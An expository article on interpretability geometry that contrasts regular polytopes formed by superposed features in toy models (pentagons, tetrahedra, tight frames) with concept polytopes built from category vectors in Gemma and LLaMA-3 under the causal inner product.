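# Two meanings of "polytope" in interpretability: packed features and members of a category

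## What a polytope is, and the two things the word names

A polytope is a shape with flat sides and sharp corners: a polygon in two dimensions, a polyhedron in three, and their counterparts in higher dimensions. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, use this geometric term for two findings. In the first, small artificial networks without enough room for everything they must store arrange unrelated items into pentagons, tetrahedra and similar figures. In the second, a language model's vectors for the members of a category, such as mammal, bird and fish, are the corners of a shape that represents the whole category.

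### Activation vectors and features

A neural network processes its input in layers of neurons. For any given input, each neuron in a layer produces one number, its activation, and the list of these numbers is the layer's activation vector. Three neurons give three numbers, which we can plot as a point in ordinary space. Two thousand neurons give a point in a space of two thousand dimensions, which nobody can picture, though lengths and angles work there as usual. A layer's activation space is the space of all the vectors it can produce. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each point in this space as lying at varying distances along thousands of directions at once. In the trained model, many of those directions represent something in the input.

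That something is a feature: a property of the input or output that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "is about an animal". The idea that networks represent features as directions is the linear representation hypothesis, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write it as a sum. Give each feature *i* a direction *w*ᵢ, and let *f*ᵢ be its value on the present input, zero if the feature is absent. The activation vector is then

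*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + *f*₃*w*₃ + …

A layer represents a French text about a dog as some amount of the French arrow plus some amount of the dog arrow. Only this addition has to be linear, and whether a text concerns a dog can depend on its words in an arbitrarily complicated way. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) give a formal version of the hypothesis in which the sum has to hold only approximately and for a stated list of properties, so a layer can satisfy the hypothesis for one list but not another.

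The weakest part of this account is the word "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit to any of them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines a feature as any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate in a network's internal representations. This definition is loose enough to cover both a random number that an experimenter feeds to a toy network and the meaning of the word "mammal".

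### Overlap, interference and superposition

The dot product measures how far two vectors overlap by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. Dividing this by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The dot product is also the simplest way to read a feature back out of an activation vector. If every direction has length one, the dot product of *h* with *w*ᵢ comes to

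*f*ᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature *j*, of *f*ⱼ times the cosine between *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ).

The first term is the value we want. The rest is interference, the effect of other active features on this feature's readout. Suppose the French and dog directions are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5. An English text about a dog, with a dog value of 1, then gives a French readout of 0.5 even though it contains no French. If the directions were 90 degrees apart, the French readout would be 0.

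However, a space holds at most as many mutually orthogonal directions as it has dimensions, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. On a flat page, one arrow can point north and another east, but a third arrow at right angles to both has to leave the page. In a space of *m* dimensions, *m* mutually orthogonal arrows are enough to build every other arrow as a weighted sum. If another arrow were orthogonal to all of them, every weight in its sum would have to be zero, so the arrow would have zero length.

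A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Prieto and colleagues add a second condition, that some decoder can recover each feature's value to within a set tolerance. Without it, a network that had scrambled its features would count as using superposition.

Recovery is possible partly because high-dimensional spaces contain many directions that are *almost* orthogonal. Their number can grow exponentially with the dimension, according to *Representational Capacity* (2026). The paper cites the millions of features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model with far fewer dimensions than features, and concludes that those features must be nearly orthogonal to one another. That conclusion is too strong, because the count proves only that the features cannot all be exactly orthogonal.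 They could still be spread evenly or bunched together, and Prieto and colleagues cite the same work on Claude for the observation that related features cluster.

Sparsity also helps. A feature is sparse if it is zero on most inputs, and it doesn't interfere with other features when it is zero. In the smallest example, two features share one dimension. Feature A points right and feature B points left, so the activation is *A* − *B*. If only A is active, with value 0.8, the readout is 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B. A ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, corrects the readout for B to 0. The scheme fails only when both features are active. If both have value 0.8, for example, they cancel and both readouts are 0. But if each feature is active on one input in twenty, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in four hundred. Shi and colleagues report that as the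 features grow sparser, the share of their variance that a ReLU decoder misses approaches zero, while any purely linear decoder misses at least half.

### Convex hulls, simplices and regular shapes

A set of points is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside the set. A disc is convex and a crescent is not. The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Puzzling the 120-cell* (Schleimer and Segerman, 2013) starts with the simplest cases, where the hull of two points is a segment and the hull of three points not in a line is a triangle. *Basic Properties of Convex Polytopes* (Henk, Richter-Gebert and Ziegler, 2017) gives the general method, which is to take every weighted average of the points, with weights that are never negative and add up to one.

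A polytope is the convex hull of finitely many points. Some of those points may not be corners. For example, a rubber band stretched around four pins in a square, with a fifth pin in the middle, touches only the outer four.

A simplex is a polytope in which every corner after the first adds a dimension, so *k* corners span *k* − 1 dimensions. Two corners make a segment, three a triangle, four a tetrahedron (a pyramid with a triangular base), and five a four-dimensional figure. A pentagon is not a simplex, because its five corners lie in a plane. A long, thin triangle is still a simplex, because the sides need not be equal. Henk and colleagues note that every polytope is the image of a simplex under an affine map, which here means a shadow, possibly a stretched one. A pentagon, for example, is a two-dimensional shadow of a four-dimensional simplex with five corners.

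Regularity is a separate and much stronger property. Schleimer and Segerman define it by symmetry. Pick a corner, an edge that ends at it, a face that contains the edge, and so on upwards; in a regular polytope some rotation or reflection of the whole shape carries any such chain onto any other. Equilateral triangles, squares and cubes pass, while an oblong rectangle fails, because no symmetry carries a long side onto a short one. One consequence is that all the corners of a regular polytope lie at the same distance from its centre. Another is that the angles between the corners, seen from the centre, are fixed:

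| Regular shape | Corners | Dimensions | Simplex? | Cosine between two corners, seen from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 2 | 1 | yes | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | yes | −1/2 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | yes | −1/3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | no | about 0.31 for neighbours, −0.81 otherwise |

In a regular simplex with *k* corners, the arrows from the centre to the corners add up to zero. If each arrow has length one, taking the dot product of this sum with any one arrow gives 1 + (*k* − 1)*c* = 0, where *c* is the cosine of the angle between any two arrows. Therefore *c* = −1/(*k* − 1).

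The phrase "seen from the centre" matters because features are directions from the origin of activation space, and the origin need not be the centre of the shape. Three arrows of length one along the three axes of ordinary space have tips that form an equilateral triangle, yet the arrows are orthogonal and do not interfere. Three such arrows at 120 degrees to one another in a plane also have tips that form an equilateral triangle, but every pair has a cosine of −1/2. Only the second arrangement involves superposition, and one cannot tell which arrangement a triangle comes from without knowing where the origin is.

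Every finite set of points has a convex hull, so any collection of vectors "forms a polytope", even the vectors for ten words picked at random from a page. "Forms a simplex" is also a weak claim in a high-dimensional space, because four points drawn at random in two thousand dimensions will almost never lie in a common plane, and so they form a tetrahedron. The claim can be weak in two dimensions too. Elhage and colleagues remark that every way of putting three features in superposition in a plane corresponds to a triangle. Any informative finding lies in which points form the shape, how many dimensions were available to them, and how close the shape is to being regular.

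### Two findings under one name

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the points are the directions of unrelated features in a small network trained on synthetic data. In the basic case the features are independent, equally important and equally sparse, and they outnumber the dimensions available to represent them. Training arranges the directions to minimize the harm from their overlaps, producing pentagons, tetrahedra and other highly symmetric figures centred on the origin. Such an arrangement is a superposition packing. The result is surprising because the figures are so regular, and the shortage of dimensions is essential to the set-up.

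*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) assigns a vector to each member of a category, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3. It defines the category's polytope, or concept polytope, as the convex hull of those vectors. The hull is a polytope by definition, so its being one is not a discovery. Park and colleagues also prove, from their assumptions, that the polytope of what they call a "natural" category is a simplex. The definition does not require equal sides or a centre at the origin, and it does not involve a shortage of dimensions.

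(A third use of the word, for the regions into which a ReLU network cuts its input space, comes from Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, and is not meant here.)

The two findings could describe the same thing, since both concern vectors that stand for features and both produce triangles and tetrahedra. However, Prieto and colleagues associate the regular shapes of the toy models with features that are sparse and uncorrelated, and the members of a category are correlated, since a word that names a bird usually does not name a fish. Whether the findings are the same affects how one reads a picture of a real network. If they are, a tetrahedron of four animal classes in a language model is a sign that the model is short of room and has packed those classes together to save space. If they are different, the tetrahedron may have formed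 even though the model had room to spare.

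## Unrelated features in a toy model: pentagons and tetrahedra

The regular shapes come from a small network whose formula fits on one line. Elhage and colleagues trained it to compress a long list of numbers into a narrow layer and then reconstruct the list. They generated the numbers themselves, so they knew every feature in advance and could read its direction from the trained weights. Nobody can do this with a language model, because its features are unknown.

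### The network and its loss

An input is a list of *n* numbers, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, each of them the value of one feature. With probability *S*, the sparsity, a feature is zero. Otherwise its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Feature 17 has no meaning beyond its place in the list. The network multiplies the input by a matrix *W* with *n* columns and only *m* rows, where *m* is smaller than *n*:

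*h* = *Wx*

This is the weighted sum from the linear representation hypothesis, with column *W*ᵢ as the direction of feature *i*. To restore feature *i*, the network takes the dot product of *h* with *W*ᵢ, adds an adjustable number *b*ᵢ called a bias, and applies a ReLU. For all features at once,

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*),

where *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns exchanged. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the loss small:

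*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

The importance *I*ᵢ sets how heavily errors on feature *i* count.

In a first trial with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity, the fraction of the time each feature was zero. When the features were never zero, the two most important ones got perpendicular directions and the other three were not represented. At 80 per cent sparsity, four features formed two antipodal pairs (arrows pointing in exactly opposite directions), and the fifth was still not represented. At 90 per cent, all five were represented, and their directions formed a pentagon.

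The main experiment uses 400 independent features, all with importance 1 and the same sparsity, and 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues report that the exact numbers of features and dimensions matter little as long as the features far outnumber the dimensions. After training, a column has a length of about one if the network represents its feature and about zero if it does not, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing 30 by that sum gives the average number of dimensions per represented feature. This average stays at one half over a wide range of sparsities because the columns have settled into antipodal pairs, although one would expect it to fall smoothly as the features grow sparser.

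### Points that repel each other on a sphere

The reason for the pairs becomes visible if we sort the inputs by how many features are active. As *S* approaches 1, inputs with no active feature or exactly one come to dominate the loss. Inputs with none only penalize positive biases. For inputs with a single active feature of value 1, Elhage and colleagues derive

*L*₁ = Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖*W*ᵢ‖² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} *I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)²

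The first sum is the error on the active feature. It is zero when the column has length one and the bias is zero. The second sum is interference, the error when feature *i* is active and the network outputs a nonzero value for the inactive feature *j*.

Without the ReLU, the interference term would be the plain square (*W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ)², and an overlap of −0.5 would add as much to the loss as an overlap of +0.5. That linear model would never reduce its loss by representing more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU sets the negative readout of an inactive feature to zero, so negative overlaps add nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active.

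Now suppose that a fixed number of columns have length one, the rest have length zero, and all biases are zero. The first sum is then constant, and what remains to minimize is

Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²,

a special case that *Math for AI safety* (2026) writes out explicitly. The columns are points on a sphere, and any two of them incur a cost if they are too close. This resembles the Thomson problem, which asks where to put electrons on a sphere so that their electrical energy is as low as possible. Four electrons form a tetrahedron, for example. Eight form a square antiprism, which is two parallel squares with one turned by 45 degrees relative to the other. The energy function in the toy model is unusual, though. Electrical repulsion weakens with distance but never stops, whereas the cost here falls to zero once two columns are 90 degrees apart.

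In two dimensions, three columns at 120 degrees incur no penalty, and neither do four in a square, because no two columns are less than 90 degrees apart. With five columns, some pair must be closer than that, so there is always a penalty. In a regular pentagon, the five neighbouring pairs each have a cosine of 0.309, so the total penalty, counting each pair once, is 5 × 0.309² ≈ 0.48. If we instead keep the square and put the fifth column halfway between two of its corners, it makes two angles of 45 degrees and the total is 1, about twice that of the pentagon.

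The same reasoning explains why antipodal pairs are common. A standard result in geometry is that *m* dimensions hold at most 2*m* arrows without any positive overlap, and that reaching 2*m* requires *m* mutually perpendicular antipodal pairs. The network can therefore represent at most two features per dimension without error, if only one feature is ever active.

Triangles and tetrahedra hold fewer features per dimension, so they need a different explanation, which is that looser packings lose less when several features are active at once. Equally active members of an antipodal pair cancel, whereas two members of a triangle with value 1 each still give 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and two members of a tetrahedron give 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. But Shi and colleagues point out that if all three features of a triangle have the same value, the arrows add up to zero, so the input produces the same activation vector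 as an empty one and no decoder can tell them apart.

In a pentagon, an active feature of value 1 produces a false readout of 0.309 for each of its two neighbours. A negative bias can cancel this but also shrinks the true readout, which longer columns can compensate for. For instance, with a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, the neighbours' readouts are exactly 0 and the active feature's readout is exactly 1. But a feature with value 0.5 then has a readout of only 0.28. Training produces a compromise with a slightly negative bias, which is why the pentagons in the trained networks do not lie exactly on the unit circle.

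### The fraction of a dimension that each feature gets

An average of one half could hide many different arrangements. To see what each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature *i* as

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²,

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ rescaled to length one. The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including *i* itself, and measures how much of every column lies along the direction of feature *i*. A feature with a direction of its own, perpendicular to all others, has *D* = 1.

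For a regular pentagon of unit columns, each feature has two neighbours with cosine 0.309 and two more distant companions with cosine −0.809. The denominator is

1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(−0.809)² = 1 + 0.191 + 1.309 = 2.5,

so *D* = 1/2.5 = 2/5. Five features share two dimensions equally. The same calculation gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 for an antipodal pair, 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 for a triangle and 1/(1 + 3/9) = 3/4 for a tetrahedron.

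When Elhage and colleagues plotted *D* for every feature at every sparsity level, the points gathered on these fractions:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | *D* of each feature | Positive overlaps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | no |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | no |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | no |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | yes |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | yes |

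Features without a direction formed another line, at 0. Several outside researchers repeated parts of the work before publication, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI obtained similar plots of dimensionality "with very little fuss". Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the original authors, later added that the structure often becomes cleaner with longer training and when more features have to fit in the same space.

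In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call the same quantity capacity and interpret it statistically as the squared correlation between a feature's true value and its raw readout, before the bias and the ReLU. In a pentagon, 40 per cent of the variance in a raw readout comes from the feature itself and 60 per cent from the other four. *D* depends only on how the arrows are arranged, so it is a poor measure of how well the network performs. The squares in its denominator count negative overlaps in full, but the ReLU removes many of them.

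### Small shapes in separate subspaces

The recorded shapes all fit in three dimensions or fewer, although thirty dimensions have room for far more elaborate figures than a pentagon. This is because a trained network divides its thirty dimensions into small subspaces at right angles to one another, each containing a small polytope.

This construction is called a tegum product. It places two polytopes in orthogonal subspaces with a common centre and takes the convex hull of all their corners. For example, the tegum product of a horizontal triangle and a vertical rod centred on it is a triangular bipyramid, which is two pyramids glued base to base. This bipyramid is also the solution of the Thomson problem for five electrons. An octahedron is the tegum product of three antipodal pairs.

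The division is visible in each feature's dimensionality, *D*. If the five corners of a triangular bipyramid shared their three dimensions equally, each would have *D* = 3/5. The experiment instead produced points at 2/3, for the triangle, and at 1/2, for the rod, with no line at 3/5. Likewise, a pentagonal bipyramid gives five features at 2/5 and two at 1/2, instead of seven at 3/7. An octahedron gives 1/2 whether or not it is divided.

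Orthogonal subspaces also narrow a gap in the Thomson argument, which covers only one active feature at a time. With 400 features and a sparsity of 0.95, an input has 20 active features on average. But when a feature is in a pentagon, only the other four features in the pentagon interfere with it. At that sparsity, all four are zero with a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, so an active feature usually has no interference.

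A network that used only antipodal pairs would represent 60 of the 400 features in its thirty dimensions. Fifteen pentagons would represent 75, and ten square antiprisms would represent 80. In each case, at least 320 features would have columns of length zero, although they are just as frequent and important as the represented ones.

The arrangement is easiest to see in the matrix *W*ᵀ*W*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product *W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ of the vectors for features *i* and *j*. For a triangle and an antipodal pair in orthogonal subspaces, the matrix has ones on the diagonal, −1/2 between any two members of the triangle, −1 between the members of the pair, and zeros everywhere else. The reconstruction formula depends on *W* only through *W*ᵀ*W*, so two networks with the same *W*ᵀ*W* and the same biases produce the same outputs.

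Elhage and colleagues describe an exact correspondence between polytopes and matrices of this kind. The columns of *W* are *n* points in *m* dimensions, and their dot products are the entries of the matrix. Conversely, any symmetric *n* × *n* matrix with rank *m* and no negative eigenvalues is the table of dot products of *n* points in *m* dimensions, and it determines those points up to a rotation or reflection. Choosing a strategy for superposition is therefore the same as choosing a shape. The triangle, for example, corresponds to keeping everything about three features except their sum. The regularity of the shapes comes from the loss, which treats every feature alike in the uniform case. The correspondence cannot explain the regularity, because it also holds for irregular shapes.

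### Why the membership of a pentagon is arbitrary

The equal treatment of features has a second consequence, which the comparison with language models depends on. If training has put features 3, 57, 120, 211 and 398 into a pentagon and given feature 58 no direction, then exchanging the columns and biases of features 57 and 58 produces a network with exactly the same loss that has feature 58 in the pentagon and drops feature 57.

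To prove this for any reshuffling, let *P* be a matrix that permutes the entries of a list, and replace *W* by *WP* and *b* by *P*ᵀ*b*. The new network's reconstruction of an input *x* is

ReLU(*P*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*WPx* + *P*ᵀ*b*) = *P*ᵀ ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W*(*Px*) + *b*).

The new network shuffles the input *x* to get *Px*, applies the old network, and then undoes the shuffle. Its error on *x* therefore equals the old network's error on *Px*. Since the features are independent and have the same distribution, *Px* is exactly as likely as *x*, and since they have the same importance, the errors carry the same weights. The two networks therefore have the same average loss over all inputs. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, note this symmetry and the symmetry under rotation for a version of the model in which exactly one feature is active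 on each input.

There are about 83 billion ways to pick five features out of 400, and any five make an equally good pentagon. They can also go round the pentagon in twelve different orders, all with the same loss. The random starting weights and random training inputs determine which features form a pentagon and in what order. Elhage and colleagues also saw features change places during training. The dimensionalities of individual features jumped from one value to another, and some swapped, with a sudden drop in the loss at each jump.

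The features in this model are unrelated by construction, so a shared pentagon is no evidence that its five features have anything in common. The pentagon reflects the sparsity of the data and the shortage of dimensions, which are properties of the whole set-up.

The argument fails when the features differ. Elhage and colleagues took five features in two dimensions, each active on 5 per cent of inputs, and changed how often one of them was active. The other four moved away from it as it became more frequent and toward it as it became rarer. Once it was about two and a half times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the rare feature no longer had a direction. The labels now matter, because exchanging the rare feature with a common one would raise the loss. Correlations between features also break the symmetry, and they influence which features share a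 subspace.

### From a bound on capacity to tight frames

The 2022 list of shapes came from observation. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) set out to derive it. They trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 uniform features each, varying the number of dimensions from 16 to 512 and the sparsity from 0 to 0.99, and added up the dimensionalities of all the features in each network. The total can never exceed *m*, the number of dimensions, and in nearly every run it came very close to *m*, which means the networks used nearly all of their available space.

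From there the derivation is short. It uses the matrix *F* = *WW*ᵀ, called the frame operator, which has a row and a column for every dimension instead of every feature. Relabelling the features scrambles *W*ᵀ*W* but leaves *F* unchanged, so *F* retains the geometry without the arbitrary labels. The denominator of *D*ᵢ is *Ŵ*ᵢᵀ*FŴ*ᵢ. If the columns span all *m* dimensions, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

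*D*ᵢ ≤ *W*ᵢᵀ*F*⁻¹*W*ᵢ,

and the right-hand sides, summed over all features, come to exactly *m*. If the dimensionalities also sum to *m*, then none of these inequalities can be strict. Equality holds only when *FW*ᵢ = λ*W*ᵢ for some number λ, which means that *W*ᵢ is an eigenvector of *F*. Eigenvectors with different values of λ are orthogonal. The features therefore fall into groups in mutually orthogonal subspaces, one group for each value of λ.

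Each group forms a tight frame within its own subspace. This means that the squared dot products of the group's columns with any unit vector in that subspace add up to the same number, λ. The dimensionality of a feature is then ‖*W*ᵢ‖²/λ. A pentagon of unit columns is a tight frame with λ = 5/2, so each feature's dimensionality is again 2/5.

The theorem does not quite give the complete description of the toy model's geometries that Ivanov and colleagues say it does. In the network with fifteen pentagons, every pentagon has λ = 5/2, so the theorem puts their 75 features into one group and concludes only that the 75 columns form a tight frame in thirty dimensions. Countless arrangements without a single pentagon also satisfy that condition. Tightness also doesn't depend on the arrows' signs. Reversing one arrow of a triangle leaves the three arrows at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. They still form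 a tight frame with λ = 3/2, but neighbours now overlap by +1/2, which the ReLU does not remove. To identify a simplex, Ivanov and colleagues have to add the condition that the arrows sum to zero, and they acknowledge that tightness does not single out any of the other shapes.

Scherlis and colleagues proved in 2022 that every arrangement that uses the full capacity consists of mutually orthogonal blocks, with the columns of each block spread evenly over its subspace. One large block satisfies this condition as well as many small ones do, so which arrangement a network learns must depend on something else.

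Another difficulty in reading the theory as an account of meaning is that its opening illustration is invented. The illustration places "rock", "paper" and "scissors" at the corners of a triangle and "heads" and "tails" at the ends of a perpendicular line, and describes the overlaps within each group as structural because the members are related. In the 3,200 runs, the features were uniform, so their triangles did not group related features.

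### How far the shapes depend on the toy model

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the structure seems "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was at least partly specific to the toy model. They expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks but called the geometry much more uncertain.

Later work bears out the caution. Shi and colleagues, surveying the field in September 2026, conclude that one has to interpret an observed shape together with the training objective and the distribution of the features. Their main example is the model of Scherlis and colleagues, which has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs instead of restoring them. Its neurons square their inputs, and for features with mean zero and variance one its loss is

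(*k* − 1) Σᵢ (‖*W*ᵢ‖² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²,

where *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i* and *k*, the kurtosis, grows with sparsity. Here negative overlaps cost as much as positive ones. When *k* is above 3, sharing dimensions pays, and the best solution for equally important features gives each of them the same small share. For 400 features in 30 dimensions that share would be 30/400, or 0.075. Every feature has a direction and all of them lie in one large block. There are no pentagons, and no features without a direction.

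Scherlis and colleagues trace the difference to a trade-off. In a large block, the network can divide capacity among the features in any proportion, but each column's squared length must be proportional to its capacity. With small blocks, the network can rescale each block freely, but the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number. Under the quadratic loss, the best lengths are already proportional to capacity, so small blocks offer no advantage. When the network is trained to reconstruct its inputs, being able to rescale the blocks seems to help.

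Small changes to the data also affect the geometry. Elhage and colleagues mention that their models do not embed six independent features in the plane as a hexagon. In the version by Chen and colleagues, where two features are never active together, the hexagon has a lower loss (0.048) than the pentagon (0.069), which drops one of the six features. Chen and colleagues also prove that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss in two dimensions, meaning its slope is zero there, so the regularity is not an accident of a particular training run. But a critical point need not be the best solution, and training can stall near a pentagon before it moves on to a hexagon.

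Whether such shapes appear in a language model may depend most on size. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, associate the polytopes with models that have only a few active features and a few dimensions. They trained the uniform model with 10,000 features, on average 50 of them active at a time. In narrow networks, the features again split into a group with directions and a group without, even though all were identical. Above a critical width, every feature had a direction. They predicted both the split and the loss without using polytopes, by treating the interference as random noise whose strength depends only on the average squared overlap between columns. Their result shows that a theory of how a wide network packs unrelated features doesn't need small regular shapes, though such shapes could still exist there.

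## Categories in Gemma and LLaMA-3: mammal, bird and fish

Park and colleagues start from a language model's next-word probabilities because the model, unlike the toy network, has no column of weights to look up for "mammal". They work out what a vector must look like if adding it makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. The corners of their polytopes are vectors of this kind.

### From a context to the next word

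A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After it has read a context *x*, such as "I have a", its final layer contains an activation vector λ(*x*), the context vector. The model also stores one vector γ(*y*) for every token *y* in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector. The dot product of the two is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

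*P*(*y* | *x*) = exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*)) / Σ exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens *y*′. The denominator is the same for every token, so it drops out when we compare two of them:

log [*P*(*y*₁ | *x*) / *P*(*y*₀ | *x*)] = λ(*x*)·(γ(*y*₁) − γ(*y*₀)).

If we add a vector *v* to the context vector, these log-odds change by *v*·(γ(*y*₁) − γ(*y*₀)), whatever the context was.

### Why the angles need a convention

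The softmax does not determine the angles between unembedding vectors. For example, suppose two tokens have the orthogonal unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). If we double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halve the first coordinate of every context vector, the dot products between unembedding and context vectors stay the same, and so do all the probabilities. But the two tokens' vectors are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 3/5. More generally, we can multiply the unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix, as long as we multiply the context vectors by its inverse transpose. We can also subtract a fixed vector from every unembedding vector, since this shifts all the logits in a given context by the same amount. The angles in the toy model can't be changed in these ways, because it uses the same columns to store a feature and to read it back.

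An earlier paper by Park, Choe and Veitch, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2023), proposed a way to choose an inner product. Concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. For example, the next word can be male or female ("king" or "queen") and, separately, English or French ("king" or "roi"). The causal inner product is a rescaled dot product under which the vectors for causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

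In practice researchers estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

*g*(*y*) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(*y*) − mean of γ),

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. This moves the cloud of vectors to the origin and then squeezes or stretches it until its variance is 1 in every direction. The ordinary dot product in the new coordinates is the causal inner product. For two unembedding directions *u* and *v* in the old coordinates it is *u*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*, the form that *Concepts Whisper* (2026) uses.

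For any two vectors *u* and *v* in the whitened coordinates, the covariance of the readouts *u*·*g*(*y*) and *v*·*g*(*y*) over all tokens *y* is exactly *u*·*v*. Two vectors are therefore orthogonal if and only if their readouts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. The method thus assumes that concepts which can vary independently are also uncorrelated across the vocabulary when every token counts equally, however common or rare. This can hold only roughly, so *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes the directions of independent concepts as approximately orthogonal.

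The results depend heavily on the choice of coordinates. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors but did not whiten them, they no longer found the right angles that their theory predicts between levels of a hierarchy. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a similar failure for sparse autoencoders, networks that decompose vectors into many rarely active features. Without whitening, the features they found in the unembedding matrix had no coherent meaning.

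From here on, all lengths and angles refer to the whitened coordinates, and ℓ stands for vectors on the context side.

### How a feature acquires a length

Suppose the attribute is "animal" and its word set contains every token that names an animal. In Park and colleagues' definition, a vector represents this feature if adding any positive multiple of it to any context vector makes an animal word more probable without affecting certain other concepts. These include every concept that is causally separable from "animal", such as the choice between English and French, and every subordinate concept, meaning any choice entirely among animals or entirely among non-animals.

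Under the second requirement, adding the vector must not change the odds of "dog" against "tiger", because the choice between them is subordinate. By the formula for log-odds, the vector's dot products with *g*(dog) and *g*(tiger) must therefore be equal. The same is true for "flower" and "car", which are both non-animals. But the odds of "dog" against "flower" must rise, so the dot product has one value for all animal words and a smaller one for all other words (Theorem 4). With a suitable origin, the smaller value is zero.

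The condition requires "dog" and "tiger" to have exactly the same value for "animal", which no real model achieves. A vector in Gemma-2B has only 2,048 adjustable numbers, but the condition covers about 256,000 tokens. Park and colleagues instead expect the values for animal words to scatter around one number and those for other words around zero, with a spread that is small compared with the gap.

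The shared value solves a problem with directions, which is that they have no length. If a vector satisfies the definition, so does the same vector at twice the length. But since all animal words have the same projection onto the animal direction, that projection can serve as the length of the vector ℓ_animal. The animal words then lie on a flat sheet perpendicular to the arrow, and the arrow's tip just touches the sheet. As a formula, the normalized projection

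ℓ_animal·*g*(*y*) / ‖ℓ_animal‖²

is 1 for every animal word and 0 for every other word.

Because these vectors have lengths as well as directions, we can subtract them. The vector ℓ_animal − ℓ_plant raises the scores of animal words, lowers those of plant words and leaves other words' scores unchanged, so it represents the contrast between plant and animal.

### The polytope of a category

The arrows for mammal, bird and fish now end at definite points. Under Definition 7, the category's polytope is the convex hull of these three points, which is a triangle. The definition also allows {dog, sandwich, running}, which Park and colleagues give as an example of an unnatural category.

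All mammal words project to one point on the plane of the triangle, all bird words to a second and all fish words to a third, while words outside the category project to zero. Adding a vector parallel to the plane therefore changes the probabilities of mammals, birds and fish relative to one another, but does not change the odds between two mammals. A point inside the triangle stands for a mixture, such as half mammal and half bird, rather than an animal that belongs to neither class.

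### Right angles between the levels of a hierarchy

"Animal" is one level above "mammal" and "bird", because its word set contains theirs. If adding the animal vector must not change the odds of a bird against a mammal, the animal vector should be orthogonal to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. Theorem 8 turns this into four statements:

| Vector | Orthogonal to | What it compares |
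|---|---|---|
| animal | mammal − animal | a parent, and the step down to its child |
| animal | bird − mammal | a parent, and the difference between two children |
| animal − plant | bird − mammal | a contrast, and a contrast inside one of its values |
| animal − organism | mammal − animal | two successive steps down the tree |

The proof of the top row uses the fact that mammal − animal represents the choice between mammals and all other animals. Because this choice is subordinate to "animal", adding the animal vector must not affect it, so the two vectors are orthogonal under the causal inner product. The next row follows because the animal vector is orthogonal to both mammal − animal and bird − animal, and therefore to their difference. The last row follows from applying Pythagoras' theorem to the lengths of the three nested vectors.

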